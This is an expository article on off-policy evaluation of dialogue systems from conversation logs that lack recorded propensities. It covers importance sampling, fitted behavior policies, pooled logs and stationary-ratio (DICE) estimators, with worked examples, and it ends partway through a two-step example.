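# Evaluating dialogue systems from logs with unknown logging policies: estimated behavior policies and stationary-ratio correction

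## Dialogue logs without recorded probabilities, and what they are used to estimate

Off-policy evaluation uses conversations that other agents held to estimate how people would rate a dialogue system. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies agents which act repeatedly and receive a score for the results. For example, a company with a help line may have years of transcripts, many ending with a customer rating. Before letting a new system talk to customers, the company may want to know how it would have done in those past conversations.

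The average rating in the transcripts measures the performance of the agents who wrote the replies, not that of the new system. The usual correction gives more weight to conversations that the new system would have been likely to produce and less to the rest. Computing these weights requires the probability with which the old agent chose each reply, which many logs do not include. Researchers disagree about how best to proceed without it.

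### A conversation as a sequence of decisions

A session is one whole conversation between a user and an agent, and a turn is one agent reply together with the user message that follows it. In *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems*, Jiang, Dai and colleagues (2021) treat a session as a Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning. At each step of such a process, an agent takes an action in its current state, and the environment responds with a new state and a numerical reward. "Markov" means that the response depends only on the current state and action. In dialogue, the state is the history, which is everything said in the session before the agent's next reply. The action is that whole reply, and the environment is the user. The reward is zero at every turn except the last, when it is the user's rating of the session.

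In *Optimizing Dialogue Management with Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Litman and colleagues (2011) set up NJFun along the same lines. This telephone system told callers about things to do in New Jersey. The population of callers was the environment, and at the end of each call the system asked for a rating of "good", "so-so" or "bad". The researchers chose a different state, though, compressing each conversation into a small set of features because they considered a full transcript an obvious but impractical choice. As Rawat (2026) explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, using the full history has the advantage of making the process Markov by construction, since nothing on record can fall outside the state. But hardly any two sessions share a history after the opening exchange, so nobody can simply count how often a given reply followed a given history.

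A policy is a rule that gives each possible reply a probability, given the history. The behavior policy (also called the logging policy) produced the replies in the log, and it may be a person or a machine. The target policy is the dialogue system under evaluation. Its value is the average rating that users would give it:

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\,[R(\tau)],$$

where $\pi$ is the target policy, $\tau$ is a whole session between that policy and a user, and $R(\tau)$ is the rating. On-policy evaluation measures this by having people talk to the system. To get such averages for 24 flight-booking agents, Jiang and colleagues had 20 people hold five conversations with each agent, 2,400 conversations in all. Off-policy evaluation (OPE) aims at the same number using only sessions that the behavior policy produced.

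### From the log's ratings to the target's value

Write a session as an opening message $u_0$ from the user, then replies $a_1, \dots, a_T$ from the agent, each followed by a user message $u_t$, and let $h_t$ be the history just before reply $a_t$. Under the target policy the probability of the whole session is

$$P_\pi(\tau) = p(u_0)\prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\; p(u_t \mid h_t, a_t).$$

The factors written $p$ belong to the user. They cover how people open a conversation, how they respond, and when they give up and leave. Nobody knows these probabilities, and they are much the hardest part of the expression to model. But the same factors appear in the probability of the session under the behavior policy, here $\beta$. Dividing one by the other removes them:

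$$w(\tau) = \frac{P_\pi(\tau)}{P_\beta(\tau)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid h_t)}{\beta(a_t \mid h_t)}.$$

Each factor in this product is an importance ratio, which is the target policy's probability of the reply the agent made divided by the behavior policy's probability of that reply. The denominator is called the propensity.

The cancellation also holds when part of the user's state is hidden. *Policy Improvement for POMDPs Using Normalized Importance Sampling* (2013) splits the probability of a record into the agent's part, which is computable, and the world's part, which depends on an underlying state missing from the record and so cannot be computed. In a conversation, that state might be the user's real goal or remaining patience. The world's part still drops out of the ratio because it does not depend on the policy.

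This assumes that the behavior policy chose its replies from the recorded history alone, and that users react to the words and not to who sent them. The second assumption may fail when the log comes from human agents. A customer who patiently answers a question from a person may hang up when a machine asks it, and then the $p$ in the numerator differs from the $p$ in the denominator. Rawat lists a general form of this requirement among the assumptions of OPE, namely that one action label must denote one well-defined intervention.

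Given the ratio, the rest is one line of algebra. The target's value is a sum of ratings over all possible sessions, each multiplied by $P_\pi(\tau)$. Replacing $P_\pi(\tau)$ with $P_\beta(\tau)\,w(\tau)$ turns it into an average over sessions of the kind in the log:

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \beta}\,[\,w(\tau)\,R(\tau)\,], \qquad \hat V_{\mathrm{IS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(\tau_i)\,R(\tau_i).$$

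The estimator on the right is importance sampling. *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy* (Hanna, Niekum and Stone, 2019) calls it ordinary importance sampling when the denominators are the true propensities. It is then unbiased if the log contains every action the target policy might take.

When rewards arrive during a dialogue, a common way to reduce the variance is to weight each reward only by the ratios for the replies up to that point, and this usually works. It makes no difference when the only reward is a rating at the end, because every reply comes before the rating and all the ratios remain in its weight.

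### Answering at once or asking first

Suppose users open with an ambiguous request, and the agent either answers at once or asks a clarifying question first. On a rating scale from 0 to 1, sessions with an immediate answer score 0.4 and sessions with a question score 0.9. The behavior policy asks in 50% of sessions, and the target policy would ask in 80%. For simplicity, the two policies behave identically after this choice, so every later ratio equals 1.

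| Agent's choice | Rating | Probability under the behavior policy | Probability under the target policy | Importance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Ask a clarifying question | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The log's mean rating is $0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.65$. Multiplying each rating by its ratio before averaging gives $0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times 1.6 \times 0.9 = 0.80$. This equals the target's true value, $0.2 \times 0.4 + 0.8 \times 0.9 = 0.80$. The calculation used no model of the user and no conversations with the target system.

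A real log is a finite sample, and chance upsets the proportions. Say that 60 of 100 logged sessions happen to contain the question and 40 do not. The ordinary estimate becomes $(40 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 + 60 \times 1.6 \times 0.9)/100 \approx 0.93$, which is higher than any rating in the log. The trouble is that the weights now add up to 112 and not to 100. Self-normalization divides by their actual sum:

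$$\hat V_{\mathrm{SN}} = \frac{\sum_i w(\tau_i)\,R(\tau_i)}{\sum_i w(\tau_i)},$$

and gives about 0.83. The result can never leave the range of the observed ratings. It also stays the same if every weight is wrong by a common factor, which is handy when the weights are themselves estimates. As *Reinforcement Learning with Partially Known World Dynamics* (2013) puts the trade, the variance falls and a slight bias comes in. The bias is easiest to see in a log of one session. The single weight cancels, the estimate is just that session's rating, and its expected value is 0.65, the log's mean. With more sessions the bias fades, and the estimator converges on the right value.

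Uneven weights also mean that a log holds less information than its size suggests. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted sessions that would give the same precision, and the usual approximation is

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w(\tau_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(\tau_i)^2}.$$

The effective sample size is about 74 for 100 sessions split evenly between the two choices. If the behavior policy had asked in only 5 of the 100 sessions, each of those 5 would have a weight of 16, and the effective sample size would be about 8.

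The method fails without coverage, the condition that whatever the target policy would do also occurs in the log. If the behavior policy never asks the question, every logged session has the ratio $0.2/1 = 0.2$ and the rating 0.4. Ordinary importance sampling then gives 0.08 and self-normalization gives 0.40, against a true value of 0.80, and collecting more sessions of the same kind changes neither figure. Under coverage the weights average 1 in expectation, so their average of 0.2 here is a warning sign, but self-normalization hides it by dividing by that average. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such ratios across the sciences, traces the same failure through several fields. Researchers call it deficient support in OPE and a positivity violation in causal inference. Jiang and colleagues concede that a log of open-ended language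 can hardly ever satisfy coverage in full.

### Why the propensities are missing

The calculations above relied on knowing that the behavior policy asked with probability 0.5. Some designers make sure they know such probabilities by randomizing actions deliberately. NJFun chose at random wherever its designers saw more than one reasonable prompt, and a system that flips a fair coin between two prompts has a propensity of 0.5 for each. Singh and colleagues had to restrict the options carefully so that a random choice would still make sense to the caller. Most conversation logs, however, come from services that were not built as experiments.

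Logs of human agents contain no probabilities because a person does not assign probabilities to the alternatives before typing a sentence. Human conversations are nonetheless among the most plentiful data. The AirDialog corpus, which Jiang and colleagues used to train their flight-booking agents, holds 402,038 conversations between human sellers and human customers. *Dialogue Evaluation with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proposes scoring several dialogue systems on a single human–human corpus. Assigning a propensity to a seller's reply would require a model that imitates the seller, which Jiang and colleagues regard as a hard learning problem in its own right.

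One can in principle recover a machine's propensities by feeding the logged history back into the system and computing the probability of the logged reply. This requires the same model, instructions and settings, and the same access to any documents or databases the system consulted. Some of these are usually gone once an operator has retired the system.

Other logs pool several systems. If a team tried four versions in a year and stored the transcripts without version labels, the propensity of a reply is the average of the four versions' propensities, weighted by how likely each version is to have been the one in the conversation, given the history so far. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) treats the behavior policy as an unknown mixture of configurations (LLM stands for large language model). Having the labels does not always help. Suppose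 the 50% in the example came from two systems randomly assigned to users in equal shares, one that always asks and one that never does. Each system's own propensity is 1, so the ratios are 0.8 and 0.2, and ordinary importance sampling returns 0.40 because neither system covers the target policy by itself. Using the pooled propensity of 0.5 gives the correct value of 0.80.

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word), and the product over tokens is the model's probability for the reply, but the decoding rule, the procedure that turns those probabilities into text, changes the reply's actual chance of being produced. If the two leading tokens have probabilities 0.4 and 0.2 and the rule discards all the others, the leading token's real chance is $0.4/0.6$, or about 0.67. A rule that always takes the most likely token gives the logged reply a propensity of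 1 and every other reply a propensity of 0, so coverage fails too. When a system drafts several replies and a filter picks one, there is no simple formula for the propensity.

Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026) observe in *OTROPE* that people reach many language models through a provider's interface that returns text without likelihoods. If the target is such a model, the numerator of the importance weight is missing too. Where likelihoods are available, they become vanishingly small for long outputs. A 200-token output with a probability of 0.5 per token has a likelihood of about $10^{-60}$. The weight depends only on the ratio of likelihoods, but small differences per token compound. If the target gives each of those tokens a probability 5% higher than the behavior policy did, the ratio is about 17,000.

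One way to work around missing probabilities is to define the action more coarsely. In *Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users*, Ozolcer and Bae (2025) ran a health coach on a hosted model and collected 350 turns from seven users, who rated 280 of them. They reduced the action to two choices, which tool to call (if any) and whether to reply concisely or in detail, instead of trying to recover the probability of each message. They then fitted classifiers to the log to approximate how often the coach chose each option in given circumstances. These propensities are far easier to estimate, but the resulting value is for a policy over tools and styles, so two systems that differ only in wording would get the same value.

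Researchers handle missing propensities in three ways. The first is to estimate the behavior policy from the log and use the fitted probabilities as the denominators of the importance ratios. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents this as the standard remedy, and Hanna and colleagues study it in detail. The second is the DICE (distribution correction estimation) family of methods, which use optimization to estimate a stationary ratio, meaning how often a pair of history and reply occurs under the target policy relative to how often it occurs in the log. These methods need neither propensities nor a model of the behavior policy. The third is to avoid ratios by simulating the other side of the conversation, learning to predict the final rating from a history and a reply, or matching logged replies to the target policy's replies by meaning.

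## Estimating the behavior policy and weighting by it

An analyst whose log lacks propensities can train a model to predict the logged replies and use its probabilities instead. The analyst first picks a family of candidate policies $\mathcal{B}$, such as a language model with adjustable parameters or a classifier over a few kinds of reply. Training then finds the member of the family under which the logged replies are most probable:

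$$\hat\beta = \arg\max_{b \in \mathcal{B}} \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} \log b(a_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t}),$$

where $i$ numbers the sessions and $T_i$ is the number of replies in session $i$. Finally, $\hat\beta$ takes the place of $\beta$ in the importance ratios, and the analyst averages the weighted ratings as before, with or without self-normalization.

The method needs only ordinary supervised learning on data the analyst already has. Hanna and colleagues, who call it regression importance sampling, prove that the estimate converges to the target policy's value as the log grows, provided the model family contains the true behavior policy. They also found that fitted propensities often give a better estimate than the true ones.

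### Why fitted propensities can beat the true ones

In the earlier log of 100 sessions, the agent asked a clarifying question 60 times, although its true probability of asking was 0.5. With the true propensity, ordinary importance sampling gave 0.93 and self-normalization gave 0.83, against a true value of 0.80. Fitting a model to this log gives an estimated probability of asking of 0.6. The weights become $0.8/0.6 \approx 1.33$ for sessions with the question and $0.2/0.4 = 0.5$ for the rest, and the estimate is $(40 \times 0.5 \times 0.4 + 60 \times 1.33 \times 0.9)/100 = 0.80$, which matches the true value.

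True propensities correct for the difference between the two policies. But a finite log also differs by chance from what the behavior policy does on average, and Hanna and colleagues call the resulting error sampling error. Fitted propensities correct for this error too, because the fitted model describes how often the agent asked in these particular sessions. They correct only for chance variation in the agent's choices, not for variation in the customers, such as a log that happens to contain unusually patient ones.

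The analyst should therefore fit the model on the same sessions used in the estimate, even though training and test data are usually kept apart. Hanna and colleagues tested this in Gridworld, a small simulated task in which an agent crosses a 4×4 grid in at most 100 steps. Over 100 trials, fitted propensities lowered the mean squared error (the average squared distance from the true value) of the ordinary estimator, the self-normalized one and a third that adds a predictive model. When they fitted the behavior policy on a separate set of trajectories, the error was high for small samples and fell to the level obtained with the true propensities only as the sample grew. Fitting on both sets together also gave a larger error than fitting on the evaluation set alone.

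How much fitted propensities help depends on the estimator. In a task of steering a point across a plane, they improved ordinary importance sampling but made little difference to the self-normalized version, probably because self-normalization already removes some of the same error. This matters for dialogue because the uneven weights there make self-normalization hard to do without.

The choice of model also affects the estimate. Hanna and colleagues fitted neural networks to batches of 400 trajectories from two simulated robots, Hopper and HalfCheetah, and repeated each test 200 times. On Hopper, the network that best predicted held-out actions gave more accurate estimates than the true propensities did, but its advantage on HalfCheetah was not statistically significant. The best predictor did not always give the best estimate. On Hopper, a smaller network that predicted held-out actions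 less well had about 25% lower error. Early in training, the network gave the logged actions too little probability, which made the weights and the estimate too large. As the network fit the data more closely, the estimate fell past the true value and ended up too low, and the researchers found no rule for stopping at the right point. A language model that has memorized a conversation log would be an extreme case, because it would give every logged reply a probability near 1.

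### How much of the history to include

Many automated agents use only part of the history, such as the user's last message. It seems natural to give the fitted model the same inputs, yet including more can help. Suppose an agent flips a fair coin to decide whether to open with a question and another to decide whether to close with a summary. By chance, 100 sessions come out as follows:

| | Summary | No summary |
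|---|---|---|
| Question | 30 | 20 |
| No question | 20 | 30 |

Users give a rating of 1 when they get both a question and a summary, and 0 otherwise. The target policy does each with probability 0.8, independently, so its value is 0.64. Each behavior occurred in half the sessions, so a model without memory estimates both propensities at 0.5, which matches the true propensities. The estimated value of the target policy is then $0.30 \times 0.64/0.25 \approx 0.77$. A summary followed a question in 30 of 50 sessions, so a model that conditions on the opening gives a denominator of $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.30$ and an estimated value of $0.30 \times 0.64/0.30 = 0.64$.

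Hanna and colleagues studied this effect in SinglePath, a five-step task with two actions. The behavior policy took the rewarded action with probability 0.6, and the target policy took it with probability 0.4. With few trajectories, only the memoryless fit beat the true propensities, and fits that used three or four earlier steps were inaccurate. With many trajectories, the order reversed. The fit that used the whole history reached a mean squared error of about $10^{-31}$, more than 20 orders of magnitude below that of the fit that used three earlier steps. The reward in SinglePath depends only on the actions, so fully correcting the action frequencies eliminates all error except computer rounding. Users' ratings depend on more than the actions, so the same correction would leave some error.

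An explanation came later from Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy*. For a single decision, they show that weighting by propensities obtained from counts gives the same number as

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\sum_a \pi(a \mid h_i)\,\hat r(h_i,a) + \frac{\pi(a_i \mid h_i)}{\hat\beta(a_i \mid h_i)}\bigl(R_i - \hat r(h_i,a_i)\bigr)\right],$$

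where $\hat r(h,a)$ is the average logged rating after history $h$ and reply $a$. The expression first predicts the target's rating and then uses the weights only to correct the prediction errors. Estimators of this form are called doubly robust, because, as *PERRY* (2025) explains, they keep favorable guarantees when either the importance ratios or the reward model is inaccurate. Prediction errors are usually smaller than the ratings themselves, so multiplying them by uneven weights does less damage.

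Weighting by fitted propensities instead of the true ones can reduce variance greatly. In an example by Zhou and colleagues, the reward is about 10 for one action and close to 0 for the other, plus 0.1 or 0.3 depending on the context. The behavior policy takes the better action with probability 0.3, and the target policy takes it with probability 0.4. If the reward has no further noise, their formulas give a variance per observation of about 37.9 with the true propensities, 0.0105 with propensities fitted without the context, and 0.0100 with propensities fitted with it. Including the context helps little here because the reward hardly depends on it.

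For sequences of decisions, Zhou and colleagues split the mean squared error into two parts:

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{\sigma_k^2}{n} + O\!\left(\frac{(k+1)\,C^{2T}R_{\max}^2}{n^{3/2}\varepsilon^2}\right).$$

Here $k$ is the number of earlier steps the model uses, $C$ is a cap on the importance ratio at each step, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, and $\varepsilon$ is the smallest probability the model may give an action. The variance $\sigma_k^2$ falls or stays level as $k$ grows. The other term, which bounds the bias, rises with $k$ and grows exponentially with the length $T$. With $C = 2$ and ten steps, the factor $C^{2T}$ is about a million. Simulations of a cart balancing a pole showed the same pattern of lower error in large samples and more bias than with the true propensities. For estimators that weight by stationary ratios, a longer history increased the error instead.

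This trade is probably unfavorable for conversation logs. Full histories almost never repeat, and any particular sentence has a tiny probability, so $\varepsilon$ is tiny too. The large-sample advantage is more plausible when the model predicts a handful of choices from a few features.

### The behavior policy of a pooled log

When several systems wrote the log, there is another reason to use the history, and it does not fade as the log grows. Suppose system $k$ held a share $\rho_k$ of the sessions and followed the policy $\beta_k$. The probability of a session in the pooled log is

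$$P(\tau) = p(u_0)\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(u_t \mid h_t, a_t)\;\sum_k \rho_k \prod_{t=1}^{T}\beta_k(a_t \mid h_t).$$

The user's factors stand outside the sum and cancel in the importance weight as before. To get the propensity of reply $a_t$, divide the sum over systems for the replies up to turn $t$ by the same sum for the replies before turn $t$:

$$\bar\beta(a_t \mid h_t) = \frac{\sum_k \rho_k \prod_{s \le t}\beta_k(a_s \mid h_s)}{\sum_k \rho_k \prod_{s<t}\beta_k(a_s \mid h_s)} = \sum_k P(k \mid h_t)\,\beta_k(a_t \mid h_t),$$

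$$P(k \mid h_t) = \frac{\rho_k \prod_{s<t}\beta_k(a_s \mid h_s)}{\sum_j \rho_j \prod_{s<t}\beta_j(a_s \mid h_s)}.$$

The weight $P(k \mid h_t)$ is the probability, by Bayes' rule, that system $k$ is talking, given the replies so far. If the operator assigned systems according to the opening message, $\rho_k$ becomes system $k$'s share of sessions with that opening.

Suppose system A asks a question at every turn with probability 0.9, system B does so with probability 0.1, and each handled half the sessions. The pooled propensity of a question at the first turn is 0.5. After one question, the session belongs to system A with probability 0.9, so the propensity of another is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. The pooled policy therefore depends on the history, even though neither system's policy does. The probability of five questions in a row is about 0.295. A fitted model that ignored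 the history would estimate it as $0.5^5 \approx 0.031$ and make the weight more than nine times too large.

The log of a help line staffed by forty people with different habits is pooled in the same sense. A sufficiently flexible model trained on full histories can learn the average policy without being told who wrote each reply, because earlier replies help identify the writer.

### How small errors multiply

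The main objection to fitted propensities is that a session's weight multiplies them. Liu, Raghu and colleagues (2018), in *Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, work out the consequence for rewards that are never negative. If every fitted propensity is within a relative error $\delta$ of the true one, the bias of ordinary importance sampling over $H$ steps is at most

$$\left[(1-\delta)^{-H} - 1\right] V(\pi).$$

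For sessions of 5, 10 and 20 turns, this allows a bias of the following size, as a percentage of the true value:

| Relative error per propensity | 5 turns | 10 turns | 20 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 11% | 22% |
| 5% | 29% | 67% | 179% |
| 10% | 69% | 187% | 723% |

Liu and colleagues also give an example in which the error grows just as fast. An agent makes $H$ binary choices and gets a reward of 1 only if it picks option 0 every time. The target policy always picks 0, while the behavior policy picks at random. If the fitted model underestimates the propensity of each choice on the rewarded path by a proportion $\delta$, the expected estimate is $(1-\delta)^{-H}$. With $\delta = 0.1$ and ten choices, the expected estimate is 2.87, while the true value is 1.

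A defender of fitted propensities can reply that the worst case requires all the errors to point the same way. If errors of about 5% were independent from turn to turn, the weight of a 20-turn session would typically be off by a factor of about 1.25, well below the worst-case factor of 2.79. Self-normalization also removes any factor that all the weights share, and the self-normalized estimate would be exactly 1 in the example of binary choices. Finally, Liu and colleagues assume that the propensities come from separate data, which rules out the correction for sampling error that makes regression importance sampling attractive.

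Errors in a fitted dialogue model are unlikely to be independent. A model that spreads too much probability over paraphrases will underestimate the probability of nearly every logged reply. Self-normalization cancels such an error only if all sessions have the same length. If the model underestimates every propensity by 10%, a 5-turn session gets a weight 1.7 times too large and a 15-turn session gets one 4.9 times too large. The estimate then gives too much weight to long conversations, whose ratings may well differ from those of short ones.

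In an experiment by Liu and colleagues, an agent moved around a map for 15 steps with five possible actions, and the researchers estimated its policy from the actions taken at nearby positions. Even with self-normalized weights, an average absolute error of 0.06 in the propensities could lead to an error of more than 50% in the estimated value. An error of 0.06 is 30% of the average propensity for five actions, 0.2, so calling such errors slight, as the researchers do, understates them a little. A model of free text may well be no more accurate.

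### Tokens, replies, acts or a few decisions

How much these errors matter depends on what the analyst counts as an action.

| Level | What the model predicts | Factors in a ten-turn session | What the estimate leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | The next token | About 300, at 30 tokens per reply | Nothing |
| Whole replies | One reply from a fixed list | 10 | Nothing, if the agents really choose from the list |
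| Dialogue acts | The function of the reply, such as asking for a date | 10 | Differences in wording within an act |
| A few decisions | For example, whether to call a tool | 10 for each decision | Everything else about the reply |

A language model fine-tuned on the log predicts replies token by token, so it can score any text, and its estimates can capture any difference between the policies. But if it underestimates each token's probability by 1%, the weight of a 30-token reply is 35% too large, and the weight of a session with ten such replies is too large by a factor of about 20. Predicting whole replies directly keeps errors from compounding within a reply, but it is possible only when the same replies recur, as they do for agents that use templates or canned answers.

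Dialogue acts fit a wider range of agents. Write a reply as an act $c$ expressed in the words $x$. Its importance ratio splits into two factors:

$$\frac{\pi(a \mid h)}{\beta(a \mid h)} = \frac{\pi(c \mid h)}{\beta(c \mid h)} \times \frac{\pi(x \mid c, h)}{\beta(x \mid c, h)}.$$

The analyst keeps the ratio for the act and drops the ratio for the words. If both policies phrase an act in the same way, or if phrasing affects neither the user's next message nor the rating, dropping the ratio for the words improves the estimate by removing noise. *Quotient DAGs for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Xie and He, 2026) makes the corresponding argument for recommender systems that build a list one item at a time. When the reward does not depend on the order of the items, weighting by the order in which the system picked them adds variance for no benefit. Xie and He merge the equivalent orders and compute the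 exact probability of each unordered list.

There are too many ways to ask for a date to list them all, so a dialogue analyst has to label the logged replies by act and fit a classifier. To estimate the target system's act probabilities for the ratio, the analyst can sample many of its replies and count how often each act occurs. The assumption that wording doesn't matter to a user is also much less safe than the assumption that order doesn't matter in a list. Two modern chatbots may choose the same acts and differ mostly in how they word them, and weighting by acts ignores that difference.

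### Deterministic systems

A deterministic system always gives the same reply to the same history, so its propensities are all 0 or 1. Fitting a model to the log cannot supply data on other replies, and it may keep the analyst from noticing that the data are missing. For example, a smoothed classifier might give the logged reply a probability of 0.7 and divide the remaining 0.3 among replies that the system never gives, which makes the ratios look like those of a randomized agent. The theorem of Zhou and colleagues does not apply, because it requires every action to have a probability of at least $\varepsilon$.

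Pooling logs from different versions of a system can restore some variation in the replies. If two deterministic versions reply differently to the same message, the pooled log contains both replies, with propensities given by the formula above. After their replies have differed once, though, the version can be identified from the conversation history, so every later propensity is again 0 or 1.

If the target policy is deterministic, a session gets a weight above zero only when every logged reply matches what the target would have said. Liu and colleagues tested a deterministic target on 1,024 runs of a cart-balancing task that lasted about 23 steps. The root mean squared error was 2.86 for importance sampling with the true propensities, 0.078 for their learned model of the environment, and 0.021 for a doubly robust estimator that combined the two. That task had a small set of actions. In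 free text, a human agent will hardly ever match a chatbot's reply word for word, so all the weights are likely to be zero, and self-normalization then divides zero by zero.

### A health coach, one turn at a time

Ozolcer and Bae applied the method at its coarsest level in a study of a health coach with real users. Seven students talked to the coach over several days, after uploading data from their wearables and completing surveys on their health literacy and self-efficacy (confidence in their own ability to cope). Their 23 sessions contain 350 turns, 280 of them rated from 1 to 5. At each turn, the coach could use web search, code, email or no tool, and reply in a concise or detailed style.

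Ozolcer and Bae fitted one classifier for the tool and another for the style, and multiplied the two probabilities to get the propensity. This assumes that the two choices are independent given the conversation and the user. They used cross-fitting, so each turn's prediction came from a model trained on other turns. This guards against overfitting, but it loses much of the correction for sampling error that Hanna and colleagues get by using the same data to estimate the behavior policy and evaluate the new policy.

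Ozolcer and Bae checked the classifiers by computing the expected calibration error, the average gap between a predicted probability and how often the predicted event occurs. It was 0.050 for style and a considerable 0.157 for tools. If a model gives a choice a probability of 0.3 when its real frequency is 0.457, the weight is about 50% too large. They also clipped the weights, replacing any weight above 50 with 50. This affected at most 0.29% of turns.

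They then compared four policies. The first never uses a tool. The second always uses one and draws the kind of tool from the pattern in the log. The third follows simple rules, and the fourth adjusts those rules to the user's health literacy.

| Policy | Objective score | User satisfaction | Combined score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never use a tool | 0.328 | −0.623 | 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198) |
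| Always use a tool | 0.229 | −0.654 | 0.304 (0.001 to 0.524) |
| Simple rules | 0.309 | −0.625 | 0.006 (−0.111 to 0.174) |
| Rules adjusted to literacy | 0.253 | −0.656 | 0.113 (−0.016 to 0.284) |

Always using a tool has the highest combined score, even though it scores lower than never using one on both the objective score and satisfaction. This can happen because the columns use different weights and estimators. The objective score adds a tool score (+1 for success, −1 for failure and 0 without a tool) to a small engagement score, both at full weight, and Ozolcer and Bae estimate it with self-normalized importance sampling. Satisfaction is a standardized rating, which they estimate with a doubly robust estimator that corrects for unrated turns. The combined score uses both estimators, and its weights depend on the user's health literacy. Satisfaction counts for 0.6 and the tool score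 for 0.2 when literacy is low, compared with 0.3 and 0.5 when it is high. Engagement counts for 0.2 in both groups. Ozolcer and Bae warn that the columns are on different scales and cannot be added together.

The weights partly explain the reversal. The policy that never uses tools always has a tool score of zero, so its 0.328 consists entirely of engagement and adds only about 0.07 to its combined score. More than 80% of tool calls succeeded, and each success counts for 0.5 with a high-literacy user. Much of the lead of the policy that always uses tools therefore comes from how the researchers chose to value a successful call. That policy's interval also overlaps all the others and barely excludes zero.

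The average also hides large differences between users. Compared with never using a tool, always using one raised estimated satisfaction by 0.525 for users with high literacy and low self-efficacy, but lowered it by 1.436 for users with low literacy and high self-efficacy. The seven users were spread over four such groups, so each figure is based on very few people.

Ozolcer and Bae treat each turn as a separate decision, so they do not multiply ratios across turns. This avoids the exponential bias, in which the same 50% error in a tool propensity, repeated over ten turns, would make a session's weight nearly 70 times too large. However, their estimates cover only the immediate effect of a choice in the situations that the old coach had already created, and they make no claim about a policy's value over a whole conversation. For example, if a slow web search at the third turn makes a user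 impatient by the eighth, the estimated value of searching does not reflect that.

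## Estimating the stationary ratio without the behavior policy

The stationary ratio accounts for the delayed effects of a reply without multiplying ratios across turns. It weights each state-action pair in the log by the pair's frequency under the target policy divided by its frequency in the log. This advantage may be smaller in dialogue, where the state is the whole conversation history.

Qiang Liu and three co-authors proposed an early estimator of the stationary ratio in 2018, in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*. The "curse" is the variance of importance sampling, which can grow exponentially with the number of steps. In *DualDICE*, Nachum, Chow and colleagues (2019) point out that this estimator and related ones need the behavior policy's probability for every logged action. These estimators also assume that the whole log came from a single policy that depends only on the current state.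 DualDICE doesn't need the probabilities or the single-policy assumption.

### Visitation frequencies and the flow equation

Let $s$ be a state (in dialogue, the history) and $a$ an action. Most methods in this family discount the future, so a reward that arrives after $t$ steps counts for only $\gamma^t$ of its size, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The target policy's visitation distribution is then

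$$d^\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \,\Pr\nolimits_\pi(s_t = s,\; a_t = a),$$

where the factor $1-\gamma$ makes the frequencies add up to 1. Write $d^{\mathcal D}(s,a)$ for the frequency of the pair in the log, whoever produced it. The stationary ratio is $\zeta(s,a) = d^\pi(s,a)/d^{\mathcal D}(s,a)$, and the target policy's average discounted reward per step is

$$\rho(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\,[\,\zeta(s,a)\,r\,].$$

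An analyst who knows $\zeta$ only has to weight each logged reward and take the average.

To find $\zeta$, the analyst can use a conservation law. The target policy reaches a pair either at the start of a session or from some earlier pair, so its visitation distribution satisfies the flow equation

$$d^\pi(s',a') = (1-\gamma)\,\mu_0(s')\,\pi(a'\mid s') + \gamma\sum_{s,a} d^\pi(s,a)\,P(s'\mid s,a)\,\pi(a'\mid s').$$

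Here $\mu_0$ is the distribution of first states, and $P$ gives the environment's response to an action. In dialogue, both describe the users.

Nobody knows $P$, but the equation has another form that an analyst can check against a log. Multiply both sides by any function $f$ of a state and an action, sum over all pairs, and replace $d^\pi$ by $\zeta\, d^{\mathcal D}$. The result, which van der Laan and Kallus (2026), in *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness*, use as the common basis of these methods, is

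$$\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\bigl[\zeta(s,a)\,\{f(s,a) - \gamma f(s',a')\}\bigr] = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}[f(s_0,a_0)].$$

The log provides $s$, $a$ and the next state $s'$. The replies $a'$ and $a_0$ are sampled from the target policy, given $s'$ and a first state $s_0$ respectively. With enough coverage and $\gamma < 1$, the stationary ratio is the only $\zeta$ that satisfies this equation for every $f$.

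### The clarifying question as two steps

In the earlier example, the behavior policy asked a clarifying question in 50% of sessions and the target policy would ask in 80%. We now treat every session as two steps. The agent either asks a question and answers at the second step, or answers immediately and leaves the second step empty. The empty step is a small example of the padding that dialogue methods use. The rating arrives at the second step, and then the next session begins. We do not discount rewards, so $\gamma = 1$.

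| Step | State and action | Frequency in the log | Frequency under the target | Stationary ratio | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opening message, question | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1.6 | 0 |
| 1 | Opening message, immediate answer | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | Clarified request, answer | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1.6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | Answered request, empty reply | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

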